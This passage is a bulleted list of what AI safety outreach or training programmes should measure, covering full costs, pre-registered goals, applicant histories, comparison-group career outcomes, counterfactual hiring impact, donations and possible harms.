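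- the full cost, including staff time, unpaid work and publicity from partners, and any income;
- the results they hope for, with definitions, in a dated public document written before launch;
- what first interested each applicant in AI safety, and which other programmes they have used, with their consent to use the answers for research;
- where participants and a comparison group, such as narrowly rejected applicants, work 18 months later, and how many of each group they managed to trace;
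- for each hire, what the employer would have done if that person hadn't applied;
- donations, letters and volunteers, with enough detail to match them to people already on the list;
- harms, such as inaccurate press coverage, complaints from people the programme put off, and recruits who went on to make AI more powerful.
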